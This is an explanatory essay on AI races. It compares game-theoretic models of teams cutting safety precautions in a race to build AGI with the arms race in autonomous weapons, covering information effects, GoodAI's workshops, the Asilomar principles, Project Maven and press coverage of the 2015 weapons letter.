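Surprisingly, the race is safest when no team knows any team's capability, including its own. At an enmity of 1, teams with no information all choose a safety level of μ/n, while a team that knows only its own capability x chooses x/n. The strongest possible team, with a capability of μ, is therefore exactly as careful as it would have been without information, and every other team is less careful.

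Public information creates a different danger, because two teams can know they are close. A leader with a small margin must then cut its precautions to stay ahead, however capable it is. Armstrong and colleagues point out that this danger gets relatively worse as skill becomes more important. With private information, the winner is reckless only if all the teams are weak at once, which becomes very rare as μ grows, whereas with public information the top two teams only need to be close together. For two teams with an enmity of 1 and a μ of 10, the risk is about 1 per cent with private information and 10 per cent with public information.

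At low enmity, public information becomes safer than private information. If e is 0.05, each team would be nearly as happy with a rival's success as with its own. With public information, a lead of only 0.05 is then enough for complete safety, and most leaders have a larger one. With private information, a weak team still cuts its precautions, because if it were more careful it would lose to slightly weaker, more reckless teams. Having no information remains the safest case at any level of enmity.

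In the two-team example with e = 1, the risk doubles from 25 to 50 per cent when the teams learn their own capability, and rises only two more points when they also learn their rival's. Armstrong and colleagues thought that teams not knowing their own capability was close to the situation in 2013, when organisations knew what resources they had but not how hard AI would be to build. Emery-Xu and colleagues treat this case as a lower limit on what a state could know, since most states would have some idea of how to build the technology. If they are right, the practical question is whether private or public information is safer, which in the model depends on enmity and on μ.

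### What if luck matters?

In the 2013 model the highest score always wins. When two teams are level, a tiny cut in safety therefore decides the whole race, which is a very strong incentive to make the cut. Real research is less predictable. Emery-Xu and colleagues kept the rest of the set-up, for two states, but gave the state with the lower score a chance of winning. If the scores are k₁ and k₂, the first state wins with probability

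1/(1 + exp(−m(k₁ − k₂)))

The parameter m is the decisiveness of the race. At m = 0, each team has an equal chance of winning, and as m grows without limit, the result approaches that of the 2013 model.

They found that risk generally rises with m, and that public information is more dangerous than private information only when m is high. With μ = 1.44 and an enmity of 0.9, public information becomes more dangerous at m = 6, where a state whose score is 0.1 ahead wins about 65 per cent of the time and one that is 0.5 ahead wins about 95 per cent. So publishing everyone's capabilities does more harm than secrecy only if a small lead substantially improves a state's chance of winning. Having no information was still at least as safe as having private information.

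Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate this with the missile race of the 1950s. In 1957 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, boasted about how many missiles his factories were making. The US Air Force privately believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead, and the United States rushed to catch up. By 1961 the United States had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. Better information would presumably have slowed the Americans down. But the Americans also sped up when the Soviet Union openly showed what it could do by launching the satellite Sputnik in October 1957. Emery-Xu and colleagues explain the difference by the size of the gap between the two countries, which was small in satellites. The cases fit their theory, but they chose them as illustrations, so this isn't much of a test.

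In a summary on the Effective Altruism Forum, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager also argued that the 2013 model failed to explain how AI companies behaved. The leading laboratories regularly published their results and kept investing in safety, although the model implies that close rivals who know each other's capabilities should cut precautions. This suggests that the race was not very decisive, but the companies might also not yet have thought they were close to AGI.

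They also changed the 2013 model's assumption that only the winner builds anything, which means that only the winner's precautions matter. If the loser's tests can also cause a disaster, each team benefits less from its own care, and the race becomes more dangerous.

### How much is winning worth, and how bad is a disaster?

The 2013 model fixes the number of teams from the start. In 2018 the economists Wim Naudé and Nicola Dimitri treated the race to AGI as an all-pay contest, in which every team pays for its research but only the winner gets the prize. A team that expects to lose does better to stay out. They concluded that only the strongest teams would take part and that there would probably never be many of them. If so, the two-team rows of the table are a better guide than the five-team rows. They also found that an intermediate prize, such as a valuable system short of AGI, makes it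 more likely that some team reaches AGI. They thought governments would then need to act more urgently, and proposed taxes and public procurement as remedies.

*Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that people who favour a race may overestimate the benefit of winning it, and that racing makes an opponent more likely to race too. In the terms of the 2013 model, a smaller prize means lower enmity, and so less reason to take risks.

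Enmity also depends on how bad a disaster is. The model sets a disaster at 0 and winning at 1, and losing falls somewhere between them. Suppose a government values winning at 100, losing at 0 and the death of everyone at −1,900. On the model's scale, losing is then worth 0.95, so e is 0.05. According to the table, two such governments run a risk of 3 per cent if each knows the other's capability. Armstrong and colleagues chose not to consider enmities above 1, which would describe teams that prefer a disaster to a rival's victory. But even an enmity of 1 is extreme if the disaster is human extinction, because the team would be indifferent between everyone dying and its rival winning.

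*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) treats the harm from an uncontrolled superintelligence separately from the harm of losing the race. Each country chooses between a complete pause and a race that carries a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe, and the paper concludes that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) comes to nearly the opposite conclusion. It finds that countries race under a wider range of conditions when the catastrophe would be worse, because a country that holds back suffers from the catastrophe anyway and also gives up its chance of winning.

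In a 2026 working paper, Ethan Bueno de Mesquita, Wioletta Dziuda and Mattias Polborn found something similar for companies. Firms may keep racing even when they expect AGI to do more harm than good on average, according to UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*. Staying out doesn't protect a firm from a disaster that another firm causes, so it may as well take part and hope to win.

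The disagreement is about whether one side's restraint makes a disaster any less likely. The fear of extinction is a very good reason to stop if each side stops when the other does, but it gives nobody a reason to stop if the other side will build the machine regardless, with about the same precautions. The 2013 model can't be used to settle this, because each team in it chooses once and cannot respond to the others' choices.

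Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors also relax the trade-off between safety and speed in the 2013 model, where a team can go faster only by giving up safety. In their model, firms can put resources into both, and when there are only a few firms, giving them more resources may make the result safer. But safety research does not always lower the risk. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, found that when countries are holding back from the riskiest version of a technology, making that version safer may tempt them to use it.

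### What if one team is behind?

The 2013 model gives every team the same enmity and the same range of possible capabilities, although one team may turn out stronger than another. Stafford and colleagues studied a race between a leader and a laggard whose knowledge grows over time. If the two are only moderately hostile, or the laggard is very far behind, the laggard doesn't use a risky technology unless it catches up. If they are very hostile and the laggard is fairly capable, it cuts corners to get ahead, and the risk falls if it draws level. Stafford and colleagues compare this to running, where someone a long way behind gives up, but someone slightly behind the leaders may be able to win only by cheating.

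In the 2013 model with public information, the riskiest race is between two teams that are neck and neck. But Stafford and colleagues argue that a bitter race with a frustrated second team can be worse than an equal one.

Some experimental evidence about laggards comes from *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), in which people played a game where they chose between safe and unsafe development over at least five rounds. After that, the game had a one-in-five chance of ending after each further round, so players did not know how long the race would last. As the title indicates, falling behind led players to make unsafe choices. They were not running a laboratory, but the result does concern real people, who do not always play the Nash equilibrium.

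### What if the race has many rounds?

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models the race as many development steps, each with a small benefit, and a large prize at the last. Safety precautions reduce a player's gains at each step. An unsafe player avoids that loss and moves faster, but may suffer a setback that wipes out its gains, and may be found out at any step and lose that step's benefit. Some players are always safe, others are always unsafe, and the rest start safe and then copy their opponent's last move. Players tend to imitate those with better results, so successful strategies spread.

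When the race is short, the prize matters much more than the small benefits along the way. Let v be an unsafe player's speed, relative to a safe player's speed of 1, and let p be the probability of a setback. Two unsafe players reach the prize v times as fast but keep their winnings only with probability 1 − p, so they do better than two safe players if v(1 − p) is more than 1, that is, if p is less than 1 − 1/v. But unsafe behaviour spreads even above that threshold, for any p up to 1 − 1/(3v), because an unsafe player who meets a safe one takes the whole prize.

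If unsafe players are one and a half times as fast, these limits are 33 and 78 per cent. When the risk of a setback is above 78 per cent, players choose safety without regulation. When it is between the two limits, they would all be better off safe, but they tend to become unsafe. When it is below 33 per cent, they are unsafe and better off for it, so Han and colleagues think regulation would do harm in that case. In a long race the prize is too far away to matter much, and safe and conditional players do well if setbacks or detection are likely enough.

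In the basic model, a setback harms only the player who was unsafe. Han and colleagues say that their results hold when the racers share the harm, but they measure welfare as the average benefit to the players, which leaves out harm to bystanders. The 33 per cent limit would be alarming if applied to AGI, since few people would accept even a 1 per cent risk of extinction for the sake of speed. But Han and colleagues wrote about supremacy in a particular domain of AI, and their model seems to suit a race between companies for a profitable application better than a race to AGI.

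Two recent papers deal more directly with the 2013 result about information. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) modelled two firms deciding when to stop scaling up a dangerous technology. They found that it helps if the firms can observe each other, because a firm considering stopping knows that its rival will see it stop and can respond.

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, then let firms change speed at any time. Safety research advances steadily, but more slowly than the firms' top speed, and disaster becomes possible whenever the more advanced firm is ahead of safety. Firms can avoid all risk by pacing, or advancing only as fast as safety does. They race when the danger is low, but racing is no longer an equilibrium when it is high. At intermediate levels of danger, both racing and pacing are possible, and each firm paces only because it expects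 the other to start racing if it cheats.

Secrecy weakens this threat. Suppose that safety advances at half the firms' top speed and that disaster strikes at a rate of 15 per cent a year while either firm is ahead of safety. A year of development at top speed raises a firm's own profits at a rate of 40 per cent and lowers its rival's at a rate of 20 per cent, and firms discount future profits at 30 per cent a year. Under the model's formulas, pacing is then worth five times a firm's current annual profit, while racing against a rival that responds immediately is worth four times. But if the rival takes time to notice, the firm that cheats gains a lead that it never loses, and if the delay is longer than about three years, racing becomes the better choice.

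This result is the opposite of the 2013 one, but the two don't contradict each other, because the models deal with different kinds of information. In the 2013 model a team learns how capable its rival is and can only adjust its own precautions, while in the 2026 model a firm learns what its rival is doing and can respond. The 2013 model is not a sound argument for secrecy in a race that lasts for years, but it still gives a reason to worry about the final stage, when two teams know that they are close and have no time left to respond.

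### GoodAI's workshops and prize

In 2017 GoodAI, a Prague company that was itself trying to build AGI, took up the problem. The firm, run by Marek Rosa, had set aside $5 million for a series of prizes called the General AI Challenge, and it decided to devote the second round to avoiding an AGI race. The AI Roadmap Institute, which GoodAI had founded, held a preparatory workshop at the company's office on 29 May 2017. The six participants included Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the Cambridge existential-risk centre. *Avoiding the Precipice* (Afanasjeva, Feyereisl and colleagues, 2017), an account of the workshop, took its basic argument from the 2013 model, including the fear that "lengthy and tedious" safety work would stop being a priority.

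The participants drew roadmaps, or diagrams of how events might unfold. One covered the period before anyone has AGI. Another began when a company builds the first AGI and followed the choices open to that company, governments and rogue actors. The participants also listed forms of cooperation and, citing the 2013 model, warned that some that seem sensible might reduce safety. They imagined a kind of helpline that would give safety advice to anyone, without asking who they were or what they were working on. This would avoid the problem because developers could learn how to be safer without learning how far ahead their rivals were.

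A larger workshop in Tokyo on 13 October 2017 brought together 14 people, including Jaan Tallinn. By then the organisers had begun to doubt that they should try to avoid the race. Rosa, Afanasjeva and Millership reported that competition could be a useful stimulus and that managing the race might be better. They planned to change the title of the round, and they postponed its launch to 18 January 2018 so that more people could help design it. They worked on the assumption that the race of 2017 was for better narrow AI and for talented researchers, with no single winner. They thought a winner-takes-all race to AGI might begin in perhaps 15 years, but they also set out counter-assumptions to this.

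The round, now called "Solving the AI Race", attracted 194 registrations from 41 countries and 59 entries, according to GoodAI. The five judges were three academics, Rosa and a partner at Zeroth.ai. They scored each entry from 0 to 3 on impact, feasibility, integrity and novelty, and on whether the people involved would accept it. Six entries shared $15,000, which was 0.3 per cent of the challenge's fund. GoodAI's *Round results* lists Kesavan Athimoolam, a freelancer, among the winners of the top prizes of $3,000. Rosa (2018) described the round in *Solving the AI Race finalists* as a first stage, meant to collect as many different ideas as possible. He invited the winners to a conference in Prague that August and said future work would focus on concrete targets and on testing how robust the solutions were.

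## How do the two races differ, and where do they overlap?

The Future of Life Institute (2017) treated the two races separately when it discussed its AI principles on its website. Its AI Arms Race Principle covered only lethal autonomous weapons, while a separate Race Avoidance Principle covered companies racing to create AI. The races differ in what the contestants want to build and in what can go wrong, but not really in who competes, because firms or states could take part in either.

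| | Weapons race | AGI race |
|---|---|---|
| What do the racers build? | Large numbers of weapons, mostly from parts that engineers already have | One system that nobody has built before |
| Is there a finishing line? | No | Yes, if the first AGI brings a lasting lead |
| How does the harm arise? | The weapons work, and they spread to other owners | The makers skimp on safety and cannot control their system |
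| Does the winner suffer too? | Perhaps later, when cheap weapons reach its enemies | Yes, as badly as everyone else |
| What does knowing a rival's progress do? | It usually calms the race | It raises the danger if two close rivals learn that they are close |
| What would an outsider have to inspect? | Factories, stockpiles and the software that picks targets | Computing centres, training runs and safety tests |

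### The finishing line

Political scientists distinguish races in quantity from races in quality. Emery-Xu and colleagues explain that in a race in quantity, rivals pile up arms while the technology stays the same, and the main dangers are war and wasted money. In a race in quality, rivals compete to develop something new, and the work itself may cause a disaster. Genetic evidence suggests, for example, that the influenza epidemic of 1977–78 came from a research laboratory. Emery-Xu and colleagues think such disasters may be much less likely than war but much worse. They also think governments have more control over them, since a government can slow risky research without stopping it.

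The AGI race is about quality, while the weapons race is about both quality and quantity. Armies first had to develop the weapons that the 2015 signatories feared, but the signatories expected every major power to do so within years. Being first would bring only a short advantage, and after that the race would mostly be about numbers.

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who had taken part in GoodAI's first workshop, made a similar distinction in *AGI*, the slides for a talk he gave in January 2019. He listed several "races" in AI at the time. Countries were competing through national strategies, companies were competing for researchers and markets, and there were also military applications. He noted that these races had different leaders and that the leaders changed. AGI was still speculative, but he thought it might come to look imminent at some point, and he asked whether there would then be "a different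 race dynamic". There might not be room for many winners, and the leader might become impossible to catch.

In this classification, military AI belongs with commercial AI, and AGI is separate. That seems right about the finishing line, because a country that is second in drones can be first five years later, but the runner-up in AGI might never get another chance. He also noted that "beliefs matter", which makes the finishing line partly psychological. An AGI race could begin when governments or firms think AGI is near, even if they are wrong.

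Peter Asaro, a philosopher who campaigned against autonomous weapons, also asked what the phrase means in the title of a law-journal article, *What is an 'Artificial Intelligence Arms Race' Anyway?* (2019). By 2025 Colin Kahl and Jim Mitre had counted five races between the United States and China alone, according to RAND. The RAND volume's editors did not ask its contributors to agree on a definition of AGI, and the contributors offered several. Without a shared definition, it is hard to say where the finishing line is. If AI improves gradually and several developers stay close together, nobody may be able to say when one of them won, and the AGI race will look much more like the leadership race.

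### Who gets hurt

Both races can trap governments that would rather not take part. *Against racing to AGI* presents the case for racing as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither raced. Two armies buying autonomous weapons may well be in the same position.

The paper then objects that racing to AGI is dangerous enough to be against the racer's own interest. If so, there is no dilemma, because each side does better by holding back. The argument is harder to make for weapons. A government with 100,000 reliable drones has made its neighbours less safe, but the drones do not threaten the government itself until somebody copies them or the neighbours respond.

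The main worry in an ordinary arms race is how neighbours will respond, though the evidence that arms races lead to war is mixed. Emery-Xu and colleagues report that early work by Richardson and Wallace linked rapid arming with war. A 1987 study found no added danger from brief periods of rapid arming, and a 1997 study found that most arms races were associated with more conflict, but not those that involved nuclear weapons or bitter rivals. The 2015 signatories' fear that the weapons would spread was therefore better supported than a prediction of war between the great powers would have been.

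### When openness calms a race

In a weapons race, each government arms against what it thinks the other side has, so an overestimate by one leads both to arm further. In Richardson's equations, two countries that would settle at 2 units of arms if each knew the other's true strength will settle at 4 if each overestimates the other by half, and will never settle if each thinks the other has twice as much as it does. Openness stops this as long as the truth is less frightening than the rumours, as it was in 1961, when the Americans learned how few missiles the Soviet Union had.

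Governments often prefer secrecy anyway. Emery-Xu and colleagues cite research showing that countries with a reputation for weakness tend to arm in secret to get a better deal when they bargain, and that countries hide what they have even when this makes war more likely.

The race to AGI has a finishing line, so news that a rival is only slightly behind matters more there than in an arms race. An army with 5 per cent more drones than its enemy is nearly as well off as one with 10 per cent more, but an AGI developer with a small lead knows that its rival could overtake it by skipping a few tests. This is why openness can raise the risk in the 2013 model. Openness also reveals when rivals are far apart, which makes both more relaxed, so its overall effect depends on how often races are close and how much a small lead is worth.

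For two teams whose enmity e is below about 0.6, the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues imply that openness is more dangerous than private information only if

μ > ((e + 1)² + e²)/(3e)

where μ measures how much skill matters compared with recklessness. At an enmity of 0.5 the dividing line is about 1.7. At 0.05 it is about 7.4, and by then the risk is below 1 per cent either way. Teams that nearly share the same goals therefore lose very little by being open. Between teams with an enmity of 1, openness is never the safer choice.

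Luck also matters, usually more early on. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb would need ranged from 1 pound to 44 tons. Nobody could tell how much a small lead mattered, and physicists in several countries were still publishing important results. By 1942 the American and British governments could forecast when they would have a bomb. They spent far more and kept their work secret. Emery-Xu and colleagues use this history to illustrate their finding that races become more dangerous as small leads become more decisive. If AGI follows the same pattern, openness will do little harm while nobody knows how to build it, and more as the race nears its end.

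They also offer two cases in which there was no race. South Africa secretly built its first nuclear weapon in 1979 and had six by 1990, and its rivals did not respond because they did not know they had fallen behind. Argentina and Brazil had the technical ability to build nuclear weapons, but everyone knew how far ahead the nuclear powers were, and neither country tried to catch up. The second case is weaker evidence because the Non-Proliferation Treaty also offered countries help with peaceful nuclear technology and threatened them with retaliation if they cheated, so the size of the gap may not have been the main reason the two countries held back.

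Two contributors to the RAND volume disagree about openness in the AGI race. Sarah Kreps thinks that the greatest danger is a long period in which nobody knows what rivals can do, and that a faster and more transparent race might be more stable. Miles Brundage thinks the speed is the problem, because it already leads companies to cut corners on safety and security. The editors present this as a dilemma, but they note that "stability" in the volume generally refers to conflict between states. Kreps's argument is about governments misjudging each other, as they do in a weapons race, while much of Brundage's is about accidents. Both could be right, because a government that publishes its progress towards AGI could make war less likely and a laboratory disaster more likely.

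### What an inspector would look for

Nuclear weapons need large, specialised facilities that an outsider can find. In the RAND volume, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue that AI is in a "dead zone" for arms control, because its civilian and military uses are closely integrated and often work identically. Inspectors could tell them apart only by looking deeply into a country's military and economic secrets, which few governments would allow.

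Inspection would be difficult in both races, but less so for autonomous weapons. A remotely piloted drone and an autonomous one may be the same aircraft with different software, and the owner could change the software after the inspectors leave. But inspectors could still count factories and stockpiles, and a few hundred weapons they missed would be only a small part of the danger.

Inspections of AGI development might fail if they missed even one project. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites a 2020 survey that found 72 AGI research projects in 37 countries, several run by people who dismissed concerns about safety. The paper also refers to the "unilateralist's curse", the problem that even responsible developers will disagree about what is safe, and if any one of them can go ahead alone, the least cautious decides for everyone.

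AGI inspectors would also have to judge how careful each project was, which is hard to do without learning how advanced it is. If they told other projects how advanced it is, they could start the kind of close race that the 2013 model warns about. They would do better to report only on precautions, not progress. Armstrong and colleagues saw a drawback in this, because secrecy makes it harder to build the trust that an agreement needs.

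### An army that fields untested software

In *Killer Apps* (2019), Scharre thought countries had less to fear from falling behind in AI than from a belief in a race that made everyone rush out unsafe systems. An army that fields unreliable targeting software because it fears a rival will do so first is close to this danger. Scharre's example was a government with an AI system that can break into enemy networks unnoticed. The first country to deploy such a system would gain a huge advantage, so a government that suspects a rival is close might cut its own tests short.

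Militaries competing to build autonomous weapons can face the same danger as developers racing to build AGI. In both races, fear of a rival is enough to make developers give up safety to save time, and the result can hurt the side that comes first. But the weapons race has no permanent winner. An army that fields better software a year after its rival can compete again, so there is less to gain from rushing. In a war, however, a year may decide the outcome, and Scharre expected the safety problem to be worst in wartime.

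The two races also differ in who is harmed. In the 2013 model, a disaster is equally bad for every team. In the arms race, if an army's software fires on its own troops, the enemy benefits, which gives the army a selfish reason to test properly. Armed forces generally want equipment that works, but they are used to accidents, which killed more than 5,000 American service members outside war between 2006 and 2020. A slow bureaucracy doesn't protect them either. The F-35 fighter took 25 years to get from the first idea to its first operational deployment, yet it went into production before its first test flight.

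Some failures would hurt both sides. In 2018 the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a group that defends civil liberties online, published a paper on AI for the defence community. EFF thought the greatest risk was that automated systems on opposing sides would interact in ways too complex to model, which could start a war by accident. Financial markets can usually recover when automated systems trigger each other, but armies may not be able to.

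EFF therefore advised armed forces to share their research on reliability, even with rivals, because the United States would be worse off if Russian weapons reacted unpredictably to situations not covered by their training data. This advice makes little sense in a pure weapons race, where each side gains from its rival's faulty weapons, but it does if one side's accident can become a disaster for everyone, as in the AGI race. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) lists both loss of control and the theft of the technology by malicious actors under the heading "Military AI Arms Race".

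### A state that wants AGI for military supremacy

This case has nearly all the features of the AGI race, including the finishing line and the danger to the winner, but the state thinks about AGI as if it were a weapon. *Keep the Future Human* (2023) claims that when military and national security leaders discuss AGI behind closed doors, they ask how to get it first, not how to avoid its risks. That claim is hard to check, but the essay's objection does not depend on it. These leaders assume that the state that builds AGI will be able to control it as it would a missile, and the essay argues that it probably won't.

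The race to AGI is more dangerous when states want supremacy. A state that wants AGI to cure diseases can benefit from a cure that its rival finds. But supremacy can't be shared, so a state that wants it has an enmity close to 1, where the 2013 model gives the highest risks.

The first AGI may also not bring a decisive strategic advantage in the military sense. James Fearon argues in the RAND volume that AGI would not let a country destroy a nuclear rival's arsenal in a first strike, or defend itself perfectly against one. The attacker could not rehearse the strike under real conditions, and the defender could use decoys, vary its behaviour at random and keep its systems off any network. If Fearon is right, even a country far ahead in AI could not safely invade a nuclear power.

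Karl Mueller, in the same volume, replies in effect that this may not help, because leaders act on what they believe. A government that thinks a rival's AGI will soon cancel out its nuclear weapons might attack first. War between rivals is the harm people usually expect from an arms race, and here it could come before anyone has built AGI. More safety work would not prevent it. A careful project might even be more exposed to attack, because taking longer gives rivals more time to notice it.

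An AGI that did exactly what its users wanted would still be dangerous. Fearon worries most that it would help individuals and small groups make biological, chemical and radiological weapons. The 2015 signatories had a similar fear about autonomous weapons that work and spread.

### Project Maven

In April 2018, Google employees urged their leaders to stop work on Project Maven and to promise never to "build warfare technology", as Defense One (2018) reported. Maven used Google's commercial image recognition to analyse drone footage. According to EFF, thousands of employees joined the campaign and some began to resign before the company backed out in June.

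Maven's software found objects in video and people decided what to do about them, so it was not an autonomous weapon in the sense of the 2015 letter. It was not part of an AGI race either, because image recognition is narrow AI, and there was no finishing line and no serious fear that Google would lose control of it.

Maven combines the competitive pressure of the weapons race with skills that came out of the leadership race. A country whose companies are good at recognising cats in photos also has a head start in recognising vehicles from the air. This is one reason Defense One called "arms race" too simple an idea. Armed forces could use AI for cyber security and electronic warfare as well as for analysing video.

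The employees' objection was still related to the one in the 2015 letter. An analyst who looks mainly at what the software has flagged may make every decision but have much less control than before. EFF advised armed forces to avoid both automation that removes people and automation that leaves them making choices shaped by an algorithm's recommendations. An army could move much closer to autonomous weapons by improving those recommendations, without ever deciding to remove the human.

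Google's withdrawal probably did little to slow the competition. EFF pointed out that governments had plenty of resources of their own and could work with companies less accountable to the public or their own engineers.

### General-purpose models in 2026

By 2026 the two races overlapped, because armed forces were using general-purpose models from companies whose declared aim was to build AGI. These AI models can do many kinds of work with text, images and computer code.

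Early that year the US Department of War wanted to be able to use Anthropic's Claude models for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to allow their use for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, and the department responded by declaring the company a risk to its supply chain. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, thought autonomous weapons might one day be necessary for defence, but that existing models were not reliable enough to control them.

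The two refusals concern different dangers. Mass surveillance does harm because the model works as intended, like the weapons that the 2015 signatories feared. A fully autonomous weapon could also do harm by working as intended, but Amodei refused because the model might fail, which is closer to the worry about AGI and to Scharre's worry about untested software. One system can pose both dangers, depending on who uses it and how reliably it follows their instructions.

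The military race has no finish line. In an interview with Luisa Rodriguez, Scharre called it an "adoption competition" over whose military culture can make good use of the technology. He expected the fastest and most dangerous adoption in cyberwarfare, where AI operates in a digital environment and physical logistics don't slow anyone down. He was also deeply concerned about automating nuclear command, because nuclear weapons must always work when a leader has authorised their use and never otherwise.

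The companies racing to build AGI have something like a finish line, or believe they do, and their speed affects their military customers, even those that don't believe in AGI. When a supplier replaces its model every few months, an army has to choose between using an older model than its rivals and fielding a new one with less testing.

An outside inspector would have an even harder time than with Maven. The same model may be used to summarise reports or to select targets, and the two uses may differ only in the surrounding software and the contract terms. In this dispute Anthropic was trying to impose by contract a limit similar to the one the 2015 signatories wanted governments to accept by treaty. But a contract binds only one supplier, and the department could look for another.

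## How did the two come to be described as one race?

In 2015 no army used a general-purpose model, because none existed. People were already talking as if there were a single AI race.

### Two uses of one phrase

The letter on autonomous weapons, which warned of a "global AI arms race", came out on 28 July 2015. Four days later the journal *AI & Society* published *Racing to the Precipice* online. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman had written the paper in 2013, and it also used the phrase "AI arms race", but to mean a contest between teams to build the first AGI. The timing was probably a coincidence, since academic papers usually wait months for publication. But from that week on, anyone who searched for the phrase could find both the letter's warning about weapons such as cheap quadcopters and the paper's model of careless laboratories.

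Some of the names on the weapons letter made confusion more likely. *Researchers Urge UN to Ban Autonomous Weapons* (2015), from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), notes that the centre's co-founders Jaan Tallinn and Huw Price signed, as did its advisers Stephen Hawking, Elon Musk and Stuart Russell. Demis Hassabis of DeepMind also signed. Someone who knew these people for their views on AGI, and heard that they had warned of an AI arms race, could easily have thought they meant a race to build AGI. Reading the letter would have corrected the mistake, because it puts "military" before "AI arms race" in two of the three places the phrase appears.

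### The Asilomar principles

The Future of Life Institute did distinguish the two races. In January 2017 it gathered people from universities and companies at Asilomar, California, to agree on principles for AI. According to the institute's *A Principled AI Discussion in Asilomar* (2017), the organisers drew up a list from existing reports and surveyed the attendees before the meeting. At Asilomar, small groups rewrote the drafts, and everyone then voted on each version. The organisers kept the 23 principles that at least 90 per cent of the participants supported.

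The fifth principle, Race Avoidance, reads: "Teams developing AI systems should actively cooperate to avoid corner cutting on safety standards." This is the worry behind the 2013 model. The eighteenth, AI Arms Race, is that "an arms race in lethal autonomous weapons should be avoided". The institute listed the fifth under research issues and the eighteenth under ethics and values.

Neither principle mentions AGI. Race Avoidance applies to any team building any AI system, and the institute did not include it in the group on longer-term issues, which contains the principles on superhuman AI. So the institute had separate principles for weapons and corner-cutting, but its principle on corner-cutting did not distinguish AGI from ordinary products.

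It had also given the narrower principle the broad title "AI Arms Race". This is presumably why Ariel Conn, writing about the principle for the institute's website in March 2017, explained in a footnote that it "specifically addresses lethal autonomous weapons" and that a later article would deal with companies racing to create AI.

But Conn began the same article by joining the races. In one sentence, she gave both "the race to create increasingly powerful artificial intelligence" and governments' tests of AI in weapons as the background to experts' fear of an "equally terrifying AI arms race". Her interviewees described different dangers. Toby Walsh was talking about armies with "stupid AI". Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, called AI weapons a weapon of mass destruction and thought an AI arms race was likely to lead to "an existential catastrophe for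 humanity". Theorists of AI risk usually reserve that expression for disasters on the scale of extinction, which the badly aimed drones Walsh described would not cause.

Dan Weld, who also signed the principles, distinguished between the dangers. He told the institute that he was much more worried about a terrorist programming an AI system to kill Americans than about a system "suddenly waking up" and deciding to do so by itself.

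The promised article, *Can AI Remain Safe as Companies Race to Develop It?* (Conn, 2017), came out in August. It presented the race as commercial and quoted Musk on why companies have to take part: "If your competitor is racing toward AI and you don't, they will crush you." But when Conn asked Patrick Lin about the principle, he answered that "competition is good, and an arms race is bad". The philosopher Susan Schneider mentioned countries with a stake in secrecy and warned that the race could end in superintelligent AI. Conn ended with Chinese companies trying to catch up with American and European ones and perhaps "beat" them. An article about companies' safety standards thus also covered the AGI race and the leadership race, and used the vocabulary of the weapons race.

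GoodAI's account of its first workshop mixes the two races in a similar way. Afanasjeva and colleagues listed five earlier works on avoiding a race to AGI. They included the 2013 model and Conn's August article, but also Edward Geist's *It's already too late to stop the AI arms race* (2016), which is about managing competition in military AI. They also warned of the first AGI that "once this Pandora's box is opened, it will be hard to close". The same words appear in the letter about autonomous weapons that the founders of AI and robotics companies had sent to the UN over two months earlier.

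### How the press reported the 2015 letter

Most journalists who covered the letter in July 2015 described the race that the signatories meant. Barreiro's *Hawking, Musk seek ban on weaponized artificial intelligence*, published by the Philippine news site Rappler, kept the word "military" in front of "AI arms race" and explained that the race would be among countries. The article's picture, though, showed a robotic arm holding a human skull.

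The American broadcaster NPR also described the race correctly. In its report, which GBH (2015) carried, Russell talked about the sentry robots in Korea and called the idea of robots that track and kill people "repulsive". But NPR added that Musk and Hawking had supported a "similar letter" in January. That letter also came from the Future of Life Institute and had some of the same famous supporters, but it was a general call to make AI safe and beneficial, and the passage NPR quoted from it was about ending disease and poverty.

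Gizmodo's *Leading Experts Sign an Open Letter Calling For a Ban* quotes the letter's main paragraph, so a careful reader would not have been badly misled. But in his own summary the writer dropped "military" and reported fears that "an AI arms race could spell catastrophe for humanity". The signatories had predicted assassinations, repression and ethnic killing, none of which would be a catastrophe for the whole species. The article's picture came from *Terminator Genisys*, a film released that month in which a computer network tries to exterminate people, and the article ended with a reminder of the institute's January letter on the risks of AI.

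Another report from that week, MacSurfer's *Hawking, Musk and Wozniak call for ban on offensive AI weapons*, describes Hawking and Musk as having "previously said AI is an existential threat". This was true and reasonable to mention about two signatories, but it could have led readers to assume that the letter was about the existential threat.

In these reports the fear of AGI is in the pictures and the background paragraphs. The news itself is about weapons.

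### The founders' letter, Putin and Musk

In August 2017 the founders asked the UN to prevent "an arms race in these weapons". This wording refers to weapons instead of AI, so it would be hard to mistake for a race to AGI, and reporters seem to have understood it. Two weeks later Scroll.in's *Artificial intelligence could be the cause for World War III* (2017) still correctly summarised the appeal as a request for a ban on killer robots, but in the subtitle of an article about a different statement by Musk.

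The events that led to that statement began on 1 September, when Vladimir Putin gave a televised lesson for the start of the Russian school year, which officials expected more than a million children to watch. His opening remarks, published in the Kremlin's *National open lesson Russia Focused on the Future* (2017), do not mention AI. He told the children that they would have to do better than Russia's rivals abroad, adding that he was "not talking about enemies of every stripe" but about competitors. He then listed space, energy, transport, biology and medicine as promising fields.

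Later in the lesson, he said that whoever led in AI would become "the ruler of the world", and warned against letting anyone gain a monopoly. He added that if Russia came to lead, it would share the technology with other countries, as it already did with nuclear technology. He also predicted that drones would fight the wars of the future, and that a country whose drones had lost would have "no other choice but to surrender".

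Putin was mostly talking about the leadership race. He was giving schoolchildren careers advice in a lesson about national competition in technology, and he treated AI as something a country can lead in and share. His remark about drones belongs to the weapons race. He did not mention AGI, but he also did not say what leading in AI would consist of, so reporters had to decide for themselves.

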